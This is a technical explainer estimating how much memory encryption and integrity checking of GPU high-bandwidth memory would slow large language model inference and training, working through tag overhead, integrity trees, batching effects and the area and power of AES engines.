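# The performance cost of memory encryption and integrity checking for large language model inference and training

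## Why text generation is limited by memory, and what protecting memory adds

An AI accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), calculates on a silicon die but keeps most of its data in separate memory chips. In data-centre accelerators these are usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM beside the die in the same package. Memory encryption scrambles data before it leaves the die, and integrity checking detects whether anyone has altered it before it returns. Together they protect a model's weights and its users' prompts against people who can reach the hardware, such as the staff of a rented data centre. How much slower does a large language model run if the hardware applies both protections to everything that leaves the die?

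Published assessments of the overhead of protecting memory differ widely. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that encrypting HBM "would impose prohibitive overhead on every memory access", because GPU programs need fast access to the weights on every pass through the model. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reported an overhead below 1% for a scheme tailored to neural network accelerators, and 20–30% for general-purpose protection. The overhead in a real system would depend on how much memory traffic the protection adds and how much memory traffic already limits the model's speed.

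### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode, it produces the output one token at a time, running the full model again for each token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic speed limits it. Decode is memory-bound, so its speed depends on how quickly data arrives from memory. Training is more like prefill, since it also processes many tokens at once.

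Each decode step reads the weights in use and the KV cache. The cache exists because of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. For every token, each layer computes a "key" and a "value", and all later tokens consult them. The server stores these so that it need not compute them again, and the accelerator reads the whole store back at every step. Its size for one request is

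2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel units within each layer's attention. For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, this comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, list 0.5 GB for a context of 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for 128,000, which is more than the model's 16 GB of weights.

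### The timing rule

An accelerator moves data and does arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

step time ≈ the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ compute rate)

Computer architects call this the roofline model. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, can read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory and perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. To generate one token for a single request with Llama 3 8B, the H100 must read 16 GB of weights, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units sit idle for more than 99% of the step. Keeping them busy would take about 295 operations per byte read, and decode for a single request performs one.

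Real steps take longer than this. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) treats the memory term as a floor for comparison with measured times. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) puts the best reported bandwidth use during decode at 55–66% of the peak, which would make a real step about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the floor. Some security traffic might fit into the unused bandwidth, so the rule gives only a rough estimate of the slowdown from protection.

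Servers get more out of each read by batching. They decode many requests together and fetch the weights once per step for all of them. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the bytes read per step as

weights + batch size × KV cache per request

A larger batch increases the arithmetic but not the memory traffic for the weights. Singh calculates that multiplication by the weights stops being memory-bound on an H100 at a batch of about 295. Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache traffic per request, because every request has its own cache. For Llama 3 8B with long contexts, *HiKV* (2026) found that the cache made up around 20% of memory traffic for a single request and over 90% for a batch of 64. *SLIM* (2026) found that the attention calculation in two models of similar size stayed memory-bound in every configuration and used about 90% of the memory bandwidth at a batch of 256.

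The same protection can therefore slow different phases by very different amounts. When memory is the limit, 10% more traffic makes a step about 10% longer. When arithmetic is the limit, as it often is in prefill and training, extra reads add no time until memory access takes longer than the arithmetic. The encryption circuits also have to keep pace with the memory, or they become the bottleneck. Hardware trends are making memory more likely to be the limit. Ma and Patterson note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

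### Keeping the data secret

Designers of protected memory usually trust the processor and nothing outside it. Gueron (2016) sets the boundary of trust at the CPU package in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, which describes the engine behind Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX isolates a program from the rest of the machine. For neural network accelerators, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can read, change or replay anything in off-chip memory or on the way to it.

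HBM differs from ordinary memory modules because it shares a package with the processor die. *SecDDR* (Fakhrzadehgan, Ramrakhyani and colleagues, 2022), a design for ordinary modules, excludes attacks inside a package on the grounds that they are significantly harder than tapping the wires on a module. A designer who accepts that judgement has less reason to encrypt HBM.

Most schemes use AES, a standard cipher that encrypts 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. A direct mode passes the data itself through the cipher. In the simplest direct mode, equal blocks of data give equal ciphertext, which exposes patterns. AES-XTS, another direct mode, avoids this by mixing the memory address into the encryption, so the same data encrypts differently at different addresses. The US standards institute approved AES-XTS for storage devices in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin,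 2010), which explains that the mode's designers wanted "encryption without data expansion". AES-XTS therefore needs no extra storage and adds no memory traffic, but every read must pass through the cipher, and decryption cannot start until the data arrives.

Another weakness of AES-XTS is that writing the same value to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext, so someone who watches the memory for long enough can build a dictionary of values for each location. Intel (2026), whose server CPUs use AES-XTS, therefore lists the mode's protection of secrecy against physical attacks as "partial".

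Counter mode closes this gap. The hardware keeps a version number for each block of data and raises it at every write. It encrypts the address and the version number together to make a pad, a string of random-looking bits, and combines the pad with the data:

ciphertext = data XOR AES(address, version number)

XOR flips each bit of the data wherever the pad has a 1, and repeating it with the same pad restores the data. The pad does not depend on the data, so the hardware can prepare it while a read is still in progress, which hides most of the cipher's delay. The hardware must never reuse a pad at the same address, because anyone with two ciphertexts made from the same pad can XOR them to cancel it out. It therefore has to keep track of version numbers, which are generally too numerous to fit on the chip. SGX's engine, as Hua and colleagues describe it, kept a 56-bit version number for every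 64 bytes of data, adding 11% to the storage needed. If a version number is not cached on the chip, the hardware has to fetch it before starting on the pad, which reduces the speed advantage.

### Detecting altered and outdated data

Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from corrupting data. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, so an attacker could corrupt a weight without being able to read it. The usual defence is a message authentication code, or MAC tag. When the hardware writes a block, it computes this short checksum from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, and stores it. When it reads the block back, it recomputes the checksum and compares it with the stored one. Because the checksum depends on the address, the check also catches a valid block that someone has moved elsewhere.

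Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues give 8 bytes of tag per 64 bytes of data as an example. Moving the tag with the data uses extra bandwidth unless there is spare room for it. Intel's optional integrity mode stores a 28-bit value for each 64-byte line in the bits that memory modules reserve for error correction. This adds no memory traffic but leaves fewer bits for correcting ordinary faults. Some systems use AES-GCM, which combines counter-mode encryption and a tag in one procedure.

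A tag still does not show that data is current. In a replay attack, an attacker copies a block and its tag, waits for the processor to overwrite them, and then restores the old copies. The check passes because the old tag matches the old block. Including the version number in the tag does not help if that number is also stored in memory, since the attacker can restore all three together.

An integrity tree detects this attack. The hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, over each group of version numbers, then hashes groups of those hashes until a single root remains. The root stays on the chip, out of the attacker's reach, so an old version number fails to match the hashes above it. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) explains why the tree need not cover the data itself. If every tag depends on a version number, and the tree guarantees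 that the version number is current, an old block with its old tag fails the ordinary tag check. Covering only the version numbers makes the tree much smaller.

The integrity tree can still be large. *Secure Scattered Memory* (Geng, Che and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 32 GB of memory with a compact layout that packs 128 version numbers into one block. There are about 4 million such blocks, and a tree with eight branches per node needs about seven levels to cover them. By the same calculation, the 183 GB of usable memory on NVIDIA's B200 GPU needs about eight levels. A read may have to fetch nodes from several levels, and a write changes values at every level up to the root. Caching recently checked nodes on the chip reduces the number of levels involved in most reads and writes, but a cache of a given size holds a smaller share of a larger tree.

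The first version of Intel's SGX had an integrity tree but protected only about 100 MB of memory. Later versions dropped the tree, according to Geng and colleagues, mainly because it hurt performance and was difficult to extend to larger memories. Intel now lists no protection against physical replay in either of its current memory modes.

Accelerators may be able to avoid this problem. They tend to move data in large pieces and in a regular order, and Hua and colleagues argue that this often lets the chip derive version numbers from its own record of the computation. If version numbers aren't stored in memory, no tree is needed to protect them, and only the tags still add traffic.

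### Memory and links

Data can be encrypted in three places around a GPU: in the GPU's own memory (HBM), on its link to the CPU, and on its links to other GPUs. Most published GPU benchmarks cover the links, testing NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which blocks the host machine from reading GPU memory and encrypts traffic between GPU and CPU. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), user data and program code pass encrypted through shared buffers in the host's memory, and the GPU decrypts them inside a protected region. The commands that launch each calculation also need encryption. On Blackwell, the GPU generation that includes the B200, the mode extends to NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell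 also encrypts HBM, but Jain and colleagues state that it does not.

Protecting memory may add high overhead even if protecting the links adds little. The weights cross the CPU link once, when the server starts, but the GPU reads them from HBM at every step. Links also need less bookkeeping because both ends can keep a running count of messages, so an old message fails the check without any stored version numbers or tree. With memory, there is no second party to keep count, and the processor may not read a block again until long after writing it.

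### Throughput loss and added latency

Papers report overhead as either added latency or throughput loss, which are easy to confuse. Added latency is the increase in the time a step or request takes. Throughput loss is one minus the ratio of protected to unprotected throughput. If protection makes every decode step 50% longer at the same batch size, a server that produced 300 tokens per second now produces 200, a throughput loss of 33%. The operator would need 50% more accelerators to restore the original output. For small overheads, the two figures are nearly equal. For example, making each step 5% longer reduces throughput by 4.8%.

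Users notice latency in two forms, which Asad and Grunseid measure separately. Time to first token, the wait before an answer begins, depends mostly on prefill. Time per output token, the average gap between later tokens, depends mostly on decode, so extra memory traffic should increase it first.

A GPU has many memory reads in progress at once, so a cipher that adds a little delay to each may barely change the number of tokens generated per second. But extra bytes for tags and version numbers take up bandwidth no matter how well the GPU overlaps its reads.

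## Calculating the extra memory traffic

The number of extra bytes depends mainly on how much data each tag covers. If the hardware keeps t bytes of tag for every B bytes of data and reads both together, memory traffic grows by the fraction t/B. A memory-bound step takes longer in the same proportion, so

throughput loss = 1 − 1/(1 + t/B)

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, every decode step reads 70 GB of weights. At 8 TB per second, this takes at least 8.75 milliseconds, which limits a single request to about 114 tokens per second. The table shows how four tag layouts change those figures, leaving out the KV cache for now.

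| Tag layout | Extra traffic | Shortest step | Tokens per second | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 0 | 8.75 ms | 114.3 | 0 |
| 8 bytes per 64 bytes | 12.5% | 9.84 ms | 101.6 | 11.1% |
| 8 bytes per 128 bytes | 6.25% | 9.30 ms | 107.6 | 5.9% |
| 8 bytes per 512 bytes | 1.6% | 8.89 ms | 112.5 | 1.5% |
| 16 bytes per 8 KiB | 0.2% | 8.77 ms | 114.1 | 0.2% |

The bandwidth of 8 TB/s is roughly that of NVIDIA's B200. Ma and Patterson list eight HBM stacks for the B200's generation, each with a maximum of 1.25 TB/s, for a total of up to 10 TB/s. Their numbers for the next generation, Rubin, give about 16.4 TB/s. That bandwidth would roughly halve the step times in the table but would not change the percentages, because faster memory also delivers the tags faster.

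The same calculation applies to error-correcting codes, because parity is also extra data to read. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2026) modelled decode for three open models on an H100 in *REACH*, a design for stronger error correction in HBM. Reading an extra 12.5% of parity with all data reduced the token rate to 88.9% of its original level, the 11.1% loss in the table.

The formula assumes that the chip uses every tag byte it fetches. HBM delivers data in units of 32 bytes, so a request for one 8-byte tag brings in 32 bytes. No bytes are wasted when the GPU reads weights in order, because the other 24 bytes hold the tags of the next three blocks, and the chip only has to keep them briefly. If it discarded them and fetched 32 bytes again for each 64-byte block, the extra traffic would be 50% instead of 12.5%. *Seculator* (2022), a design for a protected neural network accelerator, reports that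 a rival scheme that keeps no tags on the chip generates 40% more traffic than its own design.

### Larger batches

Each step also reads the KV cache. For a model with the shape of Meta's Llama 3 70B (80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head), the cache takes up about 164 KB per token at 8 bits per number. A sequence of 8,192 tokens therefore needs 1.34 GB, and a batch of 64 such sequences needs 86 GB. Including the weights, each step reads 156 GB and takes at least 19.5 ms.

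Arithmetic is still far from the limit. A B200 performs about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak. The batch needs about 9 trillion operations for the weights and 1.4 trillion for attention, which take 2.3 ms in all at that rate, less than an eighth of the time needed for memory traffic.

Reading 8 bytes of tags for every 64 bytes of data adds 1.1 ms to the step for a single sequence of this length and 2.4 ms for the batch of 64 sequences. Throughput falls by 11.1% in both cases. Serving more users at once doesn't reduce this percentage, because tag traffic grows in proportion to the data. By contrast, a fixed delay per step, such as the one that confidential-computing mode adds, becomes a smaller share of the step as the batch grows.

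### When arithmetic hides the tags

On the B200, multiplication by 8-bit weights becomes compute-bound at a batch size of about 280. Above about 320, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights and their tags, so the tags on the weights don't slow the multiplication.

With long contexts, no batch size makes the step as a whole compute-bound. Each extra sequence adds about 31 microseconds of arithmetic for the weights. It also adds about 20 nanoseconds of cache reading, and very little arithmetic, for every token in its context. Beyond a context of roughly 1,560 tokens, each extra sequence therefore adds more reading time than arithmetic time.

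With shorter contexts, some of the extra memory traffic overlaps with arithmetic, but not all of it. The GPU runs attention and the weight multiplications one after the other, so it can't use spare memory time during the multiplications to read the tags on the KV cache. For 500 sequences with 500 tokens of context each, the weight multiplications need 15.6 ms of arithmetic, which is enough to cover the 9.8 ms of reading weights and their tags. Attention reads 41 GB of cache, which takes 5.1 ms without tags and 5.8 ms with them. The whole step takes about 3% longer.

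The extra memory traffic barely slows prefill. A prompt of 8,192 tokens needs about 255 ms of arithmetic for the weights alone, while reading the weights once takes 8.75 ms, and tags add 1.1 ms to that. Prefill also moves activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, but total traffic could reach almost 30 times the weight traffic before memory slowed the large multiplications. Operations that do little arithmetic per byte, such as normalising a layer's outputs, would still slow down. A prompt with fewer than about 280 tokens is memory-bound, like decode, if the server processes it alone.

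These thresholds use peak rates, which real programs do not reach, but the general pattern should still hold. At 8,192 tokens of context, the gap between memory time and arithmetic time is too large for ordinary inefficiency to close.

### Writes

Decode writes very little because each step appends only one entry per sequence to the KV cache. For the batch of 64, each step writes 10 MB and reads 156 GB. In the models that Xie and colleagues examined, writes made up between 0.0004% and 0.0007% of the traffic.

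A small write can still move much more data than it changes, since a tag depends on the whole block it covers. To change part of a block, the chip has to read the rest to compute the new tag. If the block has a single version number, the chip must also encrypt the block again and write all of it back. HBM adds more traffic because the controller must read the old data before a write of less than 32 bytes, according to Synopsys' *What Designers Need to Know About HBM3*. Updating a lone 8-byte tag therefore takes a 32-byte read and a 32-byte write.

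In the 70-billion-parameter example, each token adds 1 KiB of keys and 1 KiB of values per layer. If each of these 1 KiB pieces falls in a different 8 KiB block, appending them for the batch of 64 moves about 170 MB per step, or 0.1% of the total traffic. If the software stores each head's cache separately, there are eight times as many pieces, each 128 bytes, and the share rises to 0.9%, more than four times the traffic from reading the tags. The chip could avoid this extra traffic by holding the newest part of the cache until it has a full block to write.

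Training writes much more data to memory than inference does. As Hua and colleagues describe, the forward pass stores every layer's activations for the backward pass, which then writes gradients. The optimizer uses these gradients to update all the weights, and it usually keeps state of its own. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages per parameter. In a typical set-up with 16-bit weights and gradients and 32-bit optimizer state, an update reads 14 bytes per parameter and writes 14.

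Updating 70 billion parameters moves about 2 TB, which would take one B200 a quarter of a second. Adding 8-byte tags to every 64 bytes of data would add 0.03 seconds. At six operations per parameter per token and half the 8-bit rate, the arithmetic for a training step on 4 million tokens would take the same GPU about 750 seconds. Spreading the work over thousands of GPUs shortens both times. Training writes a lot of data that needs protection, but the tags should add little time as long as arithmetic takes up most of each step.

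### Version numbers and tree nodes

The table counts only tags, but version numbers stored in memory and the tree that protects them add more traffic. *SYNERGY* (Saileshwar, Nair and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a design for protected server memory, gives the storage for a conventional layout as 12.5% for version numbers, 12.5% for tags and 1.8% for the tree. The tree is small because each node covers eight blocks of the level below. Its lowest level is an eighth of the size of the version numbers, the next level is an eighth of that, and the total approaches one-seventh of the size of the version numbers.

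If the GPU reads everything once and in order, traffic grows by the same 26.8%. The step in the example then takes 11.1 ms instead of 8.75 ms, and throughput falls by 21%.

Packing the version numbers more tightly removes most of this overhead. *A Write-Friendly and Fast-Recovery Scheme for Security Metadata in NVM* (Huang and Hua, 2019) describes a common layout in which a 64-byte block holds one 64-bit number shared by 64 blocks of data and a separate 7-bit number for each. Version numbers then take 1.6% of the data's size and the tree about 0.2%. Adding an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data brings the total to 14.3%. However, a 7-bit number runs out after 128 writes, and the hardware must then raise the shared number and encrypt all 64 blocks again. *Reducing the Overhead of Authenticated Memory Encryption Using Delta Encoding and ECC Memory* (Yitbarek and Austin, 2018) describes a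 different encoding that cuts the storage for version numbers sixfold.

Scattered reads can add much more traffic than these percentages suggest. With an eight-level tree and nothing cached, reading one 64-byte block can require reading about nine other blocks of the same size, not counting the tag. For writes, Huang and Hua describe a lazy method that avoids updating the tree all the way to the root each time. A write to memory changes only the node directly above the written block, and the next node up changes only when the modified node leaves the on-chip cache.

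Little of this is necessary for language models. The weights do not change during inference, so Hua and colleagues give them all one version number, stored in an on-chip register. The same method works in training, because each update rewrites every weight exactly once. A second register counts training iterations, and combining that count with the layer's number gives a new version number for activations and gradients. Their study predates today's language models and does not cover the KV cache. But cache entries do not change until the server reuses their space for another request, so a similar scheme looks possible.

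### Memory taken from the KV cache

Tags also take up memory capacity. The B200 has 183 GB, so 70 GB of weights leave 113 GB for the KV cache, enough for 84 sequences of 8,192 tokens if nothing else needs space. With 8 bytes of tag per 64 bytes of data, the memory holds only 163 GB of data, and 69 sequences fit. With 8 bytes of tag per 512 bytes of data, 82 sequences fit, and with 16 bytes per 8 KiB, 83 fit.

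For a server that fills its memory, this loss replaces the 11.1% from the formula. Each step reads the whole memory with or without tags, so it takes about 23 ms either way, but it produces 69 tokens instead of 84. Throughput falls by 18%. In general,

loss with full memory = (t/B) ÷ (1 + t/B) × memory ÷ (memory − weights)

The last factor is 1.6 here, and it grows as the weights take up more of the memory. Many operators stop adding requests before the memory is full, to keep responses fast. The unused memory can then hold the tags, and the loss stays at 11.1%. The batch of 64 in the earlier example still fits, since its data and tags total 175 GB.

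### The price of larger blocks

Very large blocks add the least traffic in the figures so far, but their first drawback is that they delay verification. The chip can't verify a tag until the whole block has arrived, so it must either hold the data back or start computing on data that an attacker may have altered.

Holding data back until it is checked takes on-chip memory. If 1,000 blocks are arriving at once, the chip needs 64 KB of buffer for 64-byte blocks and 8 MB for 8 KiB blocks. Accelerators already load data into on-chip memory in large pieces before using it, which may provide some of that space. Computing on data before it is checked avoids the wait, but the chip must keep every result that depends on unchecked data from leaving until the check is complete, and discard the result if the check fails.

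The other problem is waste. A program that needs part of a block must fetch all of it. Suppose it reads a run of R bytes that starts at an arbitrary point within a block. On average it fetches about B bytes that it doesn't need, counting both ends of the run, so

extra traffic ≈ t/B + B/R

The sum is smallest when B equals the square root of t × R. For 8-byte tags and runs of 2 KiB, the best block size is 128 bytes and the extra traffic is 12.5%. For runs of 1 MiB, the best size is about 3 KB and the extra traffic is 0.6%. Software can avoid the waste by aligning its data with the blocks.

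Large blocks suit weights because the GPU reads long stretches of them in a fixed order. They suit the KV cache less well because serving software usually divides it into pages that may lie anywhere in memory. Xie and colleagues assume pages of 16 tokens. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one layer's keys for 16 tokens fill 16 KiB, or two 8 KiB blocks. If the operator splits each layer across eight GPUs (tensor parallelism), each GPU stores only 2 KiB of those keys. An 8 KiB block would then cover parts of several unrelated pages.

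Sparse attention methods make the waste worse. They save bandwidth by reading only the cached tokens that seem relevant. If a selected token has 1 KiB of keys and its neighbours aren't needed, an 8 KiB block makes the GPU read eight times as much as it needs, which could cancel the saving.

Designs for neural network accelerators face the same choice. *SeDA* (2025) found that increasing the block size from 64 to 512 bytes reduced memory traffic significantly, but warned that blocks that don't match the way the accelerator reads its data can hinder memory access. Hua and colleagues choose the largest block size that divides evenly into every piece the accelerator reads or writes. Some designs go further and keep one tag for a whole layer, which is small enough to stay on the chip. Xuan and colleagues object that layers often divide the same data differently, so a tag computed when one layer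 writes the data may not match the way the next layer reads it.

*Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives a small example from image processing. A calculation needs a square of 25 values, and each tag covers two neighbouring values, so the accelerator has to read 30 values, five of which the calculation doesn't use, and handle 15 tags. The paper also points out that partial results, which the chip writes out and reads back several times, need a new tag each time. Image models typically use overlapping squares, but the matrix multiplications in a language model have no such overlap, so the weights are an easier case than the ones most of these designs were built for.

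### Tags in error-correction bits

A small block needs no extra traffic if its tag fits in space that the memory already transfers with the data. Server memory modules often have eight chips for data and a ninth for an error-correcting code, which takes 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data. The processor reads all nine chips at once.

Saileshwar and colleagues put an 8-byte tag in the ninth chip. The tag detects accidental errors as well as tampering, because either one changes the data. To repair errors, the design also stores 8 bytes of parity elsewhere in memory for every 64 bytes of data. The processor reads the parity only when a check fails, then tries rebuilding each chip's contents in turn until the tag matches. This can recover the data when a whole chip fails, whereas the usual code corrects single-bit errors.

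The parity still takes up 12.5% of the storage, and every write has to update it. Decode writes so little that this traffic would be negligible, but training would generate more. Repeated attempts at repair also give a forged block more chances to pass, so with up to 16 attempts, a 64-bit tag is only as strong as a 60-bit one.

Other designs fit the tag and the error correction into the same bits. Yitbarek and Austin replaced the standard error-correcting code with a tag and parity. The 28-bit tag in Intel's integrity mode also shares space with the error correction. A forged block has a 1 in 268 million chance of passing each check with a 28-bit tag, compared with about 1 in 18 quintillion with a 64-bit tag.

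HBM has less room for tags than common server modules do. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for better error correction, reports that HBM4 gives the processor 2 bytes of check bits per 32 bytes of data, half the proportion in those modules. The memory device has another 4 bytes for its own corrections, which the processor can't use. A full 8-byte tag would therefore take all the check bits of 128 bytes of data, and the processor would have to read all 128 bytes to verify it. Xie and colleagues carry 6 bytes with every 32 by reusing signal lines that HBM already has, but their design requires modified memory devices and uses all 6 bytes for error correction.

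The function a tag would replace depends on how the processor uses those 2 bytes now. According to Kim and colleagues, most systems use them for a CRC, a checksum that detects errors but can't correct them, and it misses about 0.002% of errors. These systems would lose little by switching to a tag of the same length, which would miss about as many errors because a random 16-bit value has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching. A processor that uses the bytes to correct errors would lose that ability, and it could no longer tell a single flipped bit from an attack.

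## Estimating the speed, area and power of the encryption hardware

Tags can sometimes travel in spare bits, but the chip still has to encrypt or decrypt every byte that moves between it and HBM. VentureBeat gives the memory bandwidth as about 8 TB/s for each Blackwell GPU and about 22 TB/s for each Rubin GPU. The Rubin figure is well above the 16.4 TB/s implied by Ma and Patterson's numbers. AES works on 16 bytes at a time, so keeping up with these rates takes about 500 billion AES operations per second on Blackwell and 1.4 trillion on Rubin.

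Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, simulated a GPU with six memory controllers, each with one AES engine that handled 8 GB/s. Together the engines could process 48 GB/s, while GPU memory of the time delivered more than 160 GB/s. During matrix multiplication, the number of instructions the GPU completed per clock cycle fell by 45–54%. Each engine took up more than 1 mm² of the chip, much more than recent designs do, so Zuo and colleagues stopped at one per controller and called adding more "ruinously costly".

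### Serial, parallel and pipelined engines

AES encrypts a 16-byte block in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key or 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. Each round replaces every byte with another, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and XORs in part of the key. A small engine uses one set of circuits for every round. A pipelined engine has separate circuits for each round, so new blocks can enter while earlier ones move through later rounds. Once the pipeline is full, it finishes 16 bytes every clock cycle.

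The co-design paper by Xuan and colleagues lists figures for three designs. The last column of the table follows from the others.

| Design | Cycles per block | Gates | Energy per block | Gates needed for 16 bytes per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 768 pJ | 1,008,000 |
| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 195 pJ | 101,200 |
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 165 pJ | 78,800 |

The pipelined engine takes about 26 times the area of the serial one, and Xuan and colleagues prefer the parallel design as a compromise. That makes sense for the accelerators they model, which have 10–20 GB/s of memory bandwidth. For HBM, pipelined engines need the fewest gates to reach the required throughput. Matching the throughput of one pipelined engine takes 336 serial engines, with 13 times as many gates in total, or 11 parallel engines, with 28% more gates. The pipelined engine also uses the least energy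 per block.

At 1 GHz, one pipelined engine handles 16 GB/s. Blackwell would need 500 engines and Rubin 1,375. A faster clock would reduce those numbers in proportion.

Xuan and colleagues avoid most of these engines in their proposed chip by running AES once for a larger block of memory. The chip then makes a separate pad for each 16 bytes by XORing the result with combinations of AES's internal round keys, so the area barely grows with bandwidth. However, this is weaker than standard counter mode because the pads within a block are closely related. An attacker who knows two pieces of data in the block can cancel the shared AES result and learn how their pads differ, and a 128-bit key gives only 1,024 combinations. The estimates below assume a full AES operation for every 16 bytes.

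### An engine for each memory channel

A chip can use hundreds of engines without much coordination because HBM divides its traffic among independent channels. Each stack in Blackwell's generation has 16 channels, so eight stacks have 128, each carrying about 62 GB/s. Four pipelined engines at 1 GHz would handle one channel's traffic. They need no data from other channels, since encrypting a block depends only on the key, the address and either the version number or the data itself.

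HBM4, which Rubin uses, has twice as many channels per stack, according to Tom's Hardware. Rambus's HBM4 controller supports up to 2.56 TB/s per stack, or 80 GB/s per channel, so five engines per channel would be enough.

The position of the encryption engines also affects the bandwidth available to them. *Naviq* (2026), a chip simulator, modelled AES cores that write to HBM on a programmable chip. Routes that overlapped on the chip's internal network competed for bandwidth, so the paper recommends placing the circuits that write data close to the memory they use. On a GPU, the engines would naturally go inside the memory controllers, because all HBM traffic already passes through them.

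Chipmakers can already license memory encryption circuits. *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption* (Neustadter, 2022) describes a Synopsys engine that handles between 128 and 4,096 bits per cycle and connects to HBM controllers. The widest version processes 32 AES blocks at once and exceeds 4 Tbit/s. At 1 GHz, 16 engines of this width would match the bandwidth of Blackwell's HBM, with two for each stack, and 43 would match Rubin's. Synopsys also sells a smaller core that reaches 128 Gbit/s at 1 GHz, the same as one pipelined engine in the table. Commercial products can therefore reach the required speed, but Neustadter gives no area or power figures.

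Rambus' *Inline Memory Encryption IP* lists similar engines, some with integrity checking. Most have optional protection against attackers who work out the key from small changes in the chip's power draw. This protection matters if the attacker can reach the hardware, but would add to the area and power estimated below.

### Delay and throughput

Adding encryption engines raises throughput but does not shorten the time each block takes to encrypt. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AES core that an AI agent designed for maximum throughput with a 128-bit key. The core has 60 pipeline stages and runs at 3.2 GHz. Each block takes about 19 nanoseconds to pass through, but the core finishes one block every cycle, for a total of more than 400 Gbit/s.

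Synopsys lets its customers choose how many AES rounds the engine performs in a cycle. Performing more rounds per cycle reduces the number of cycles but tends to limit the clock speed. Neustadter gives a minimum delay of four cycles for the 2022 engine. *Securing Every Memory Path* (Neustadter, 2026) gives two cycles for encryption built into controllers for ordinary memory.

Counter mode can hide the decryption delay because the hardware can compute the pad, the value that decrypts the data, while the data is being fetched from memory. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a decryption engine for the AI chips in phones, cars and other small devices. No one has manufactured it, so Naskar took timings from three existing processors. On all three, the pad was ready before the data. Computing the pad for 64 bytes took between 4 and 17 nanoseconds, and fetching data from memory took between 39 and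 72.

The chip has to store each pad until its data arrives. Naskar calculates the space needed as bandwidth multiplied by waiting time, which comes to 2.2 KB for 22.4 GB/s and a wait of 100 nanoseconds. With the same wait, Blackwell would need 0.8 MB and Rubin 2.2 MB. This is a modest addition to the tens of megabytes of cache on a data-centre GPU.

A direct mode such as AES-XTS can't hide its delay in this way, and Naskar estimates that it would cut throughput to 72% of normal on one of the three processors. But the calculation adds the AES time to every memory access, as if the chip decrypted each block before fetching the next. A GPU overlaps its reads, so the loss should be much smaller.

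### Scaling published designs to HBM bandwidth

Naskar's engine would handle 179 Gbit/s, or 22.4 GB/s. The paper's projected area of 0.04 mm² comes from multiplying about 100,000 gates by 0.4 square micrometres per gate, a typical size in a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. At 0.5 picojoules per bit, the engine would draw 90 milliwatts.

The table below extrapolates from three designs by replicating each one until the copies together match HBM's bandwidth. No one has built such an array. In the second row, the area is based on Naskar's gate size, and the clock speed is 1 GHz.

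| Basis | Blackwell, 8 TB/s | Rubin, 22 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Naskar | 357 engines, 14 mm², 32 W | 982 engines, 39 mm², 88 W |
| Xuan and colleagues, pipelined | 500 engines, 16 mm², 83 W | 1,375 engines, 43 mm², 227 W |
| Krishna and colleagues | 156 engines, 17 mm², no power figure | 430 engines, 48 mm², no power figure |

Blackwell's B200 has two dies with a total area of about 1,600 mm², so all three estimates come to around 1% of its silicon. The agreement is partly luck, because Naskar's projection includes no separate allowance for wiring and assumes that a single pipeline can run at 1.4 GHz. At 700 MHz, the paper's alternative, each engine needs two pipelines, and the total area rises from 14 mm² to 29 mm².

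The core in *Design Conductor 2.0* has a complete layout, 333 micrometres on each side, so its area includes wiring. Krishna and colleagues used a research model of a 7-nanometre process, in which gates are several times smaller than at 28 nanometres. The core should therefore need much less area than Naskar's for the same throughput, but it needs slightly more. One likely reason is that the agent was told area and power did not matter. The core's clock is also faster than a GPU's. If the cores ran at 2 GHz instead, Blackwell would need 250 of them, with a total area of 28 mm². NVIDIA manufactures Blackwell in a denser process than either design used, so a design that aimed for small size could probably take less area than the table shows.

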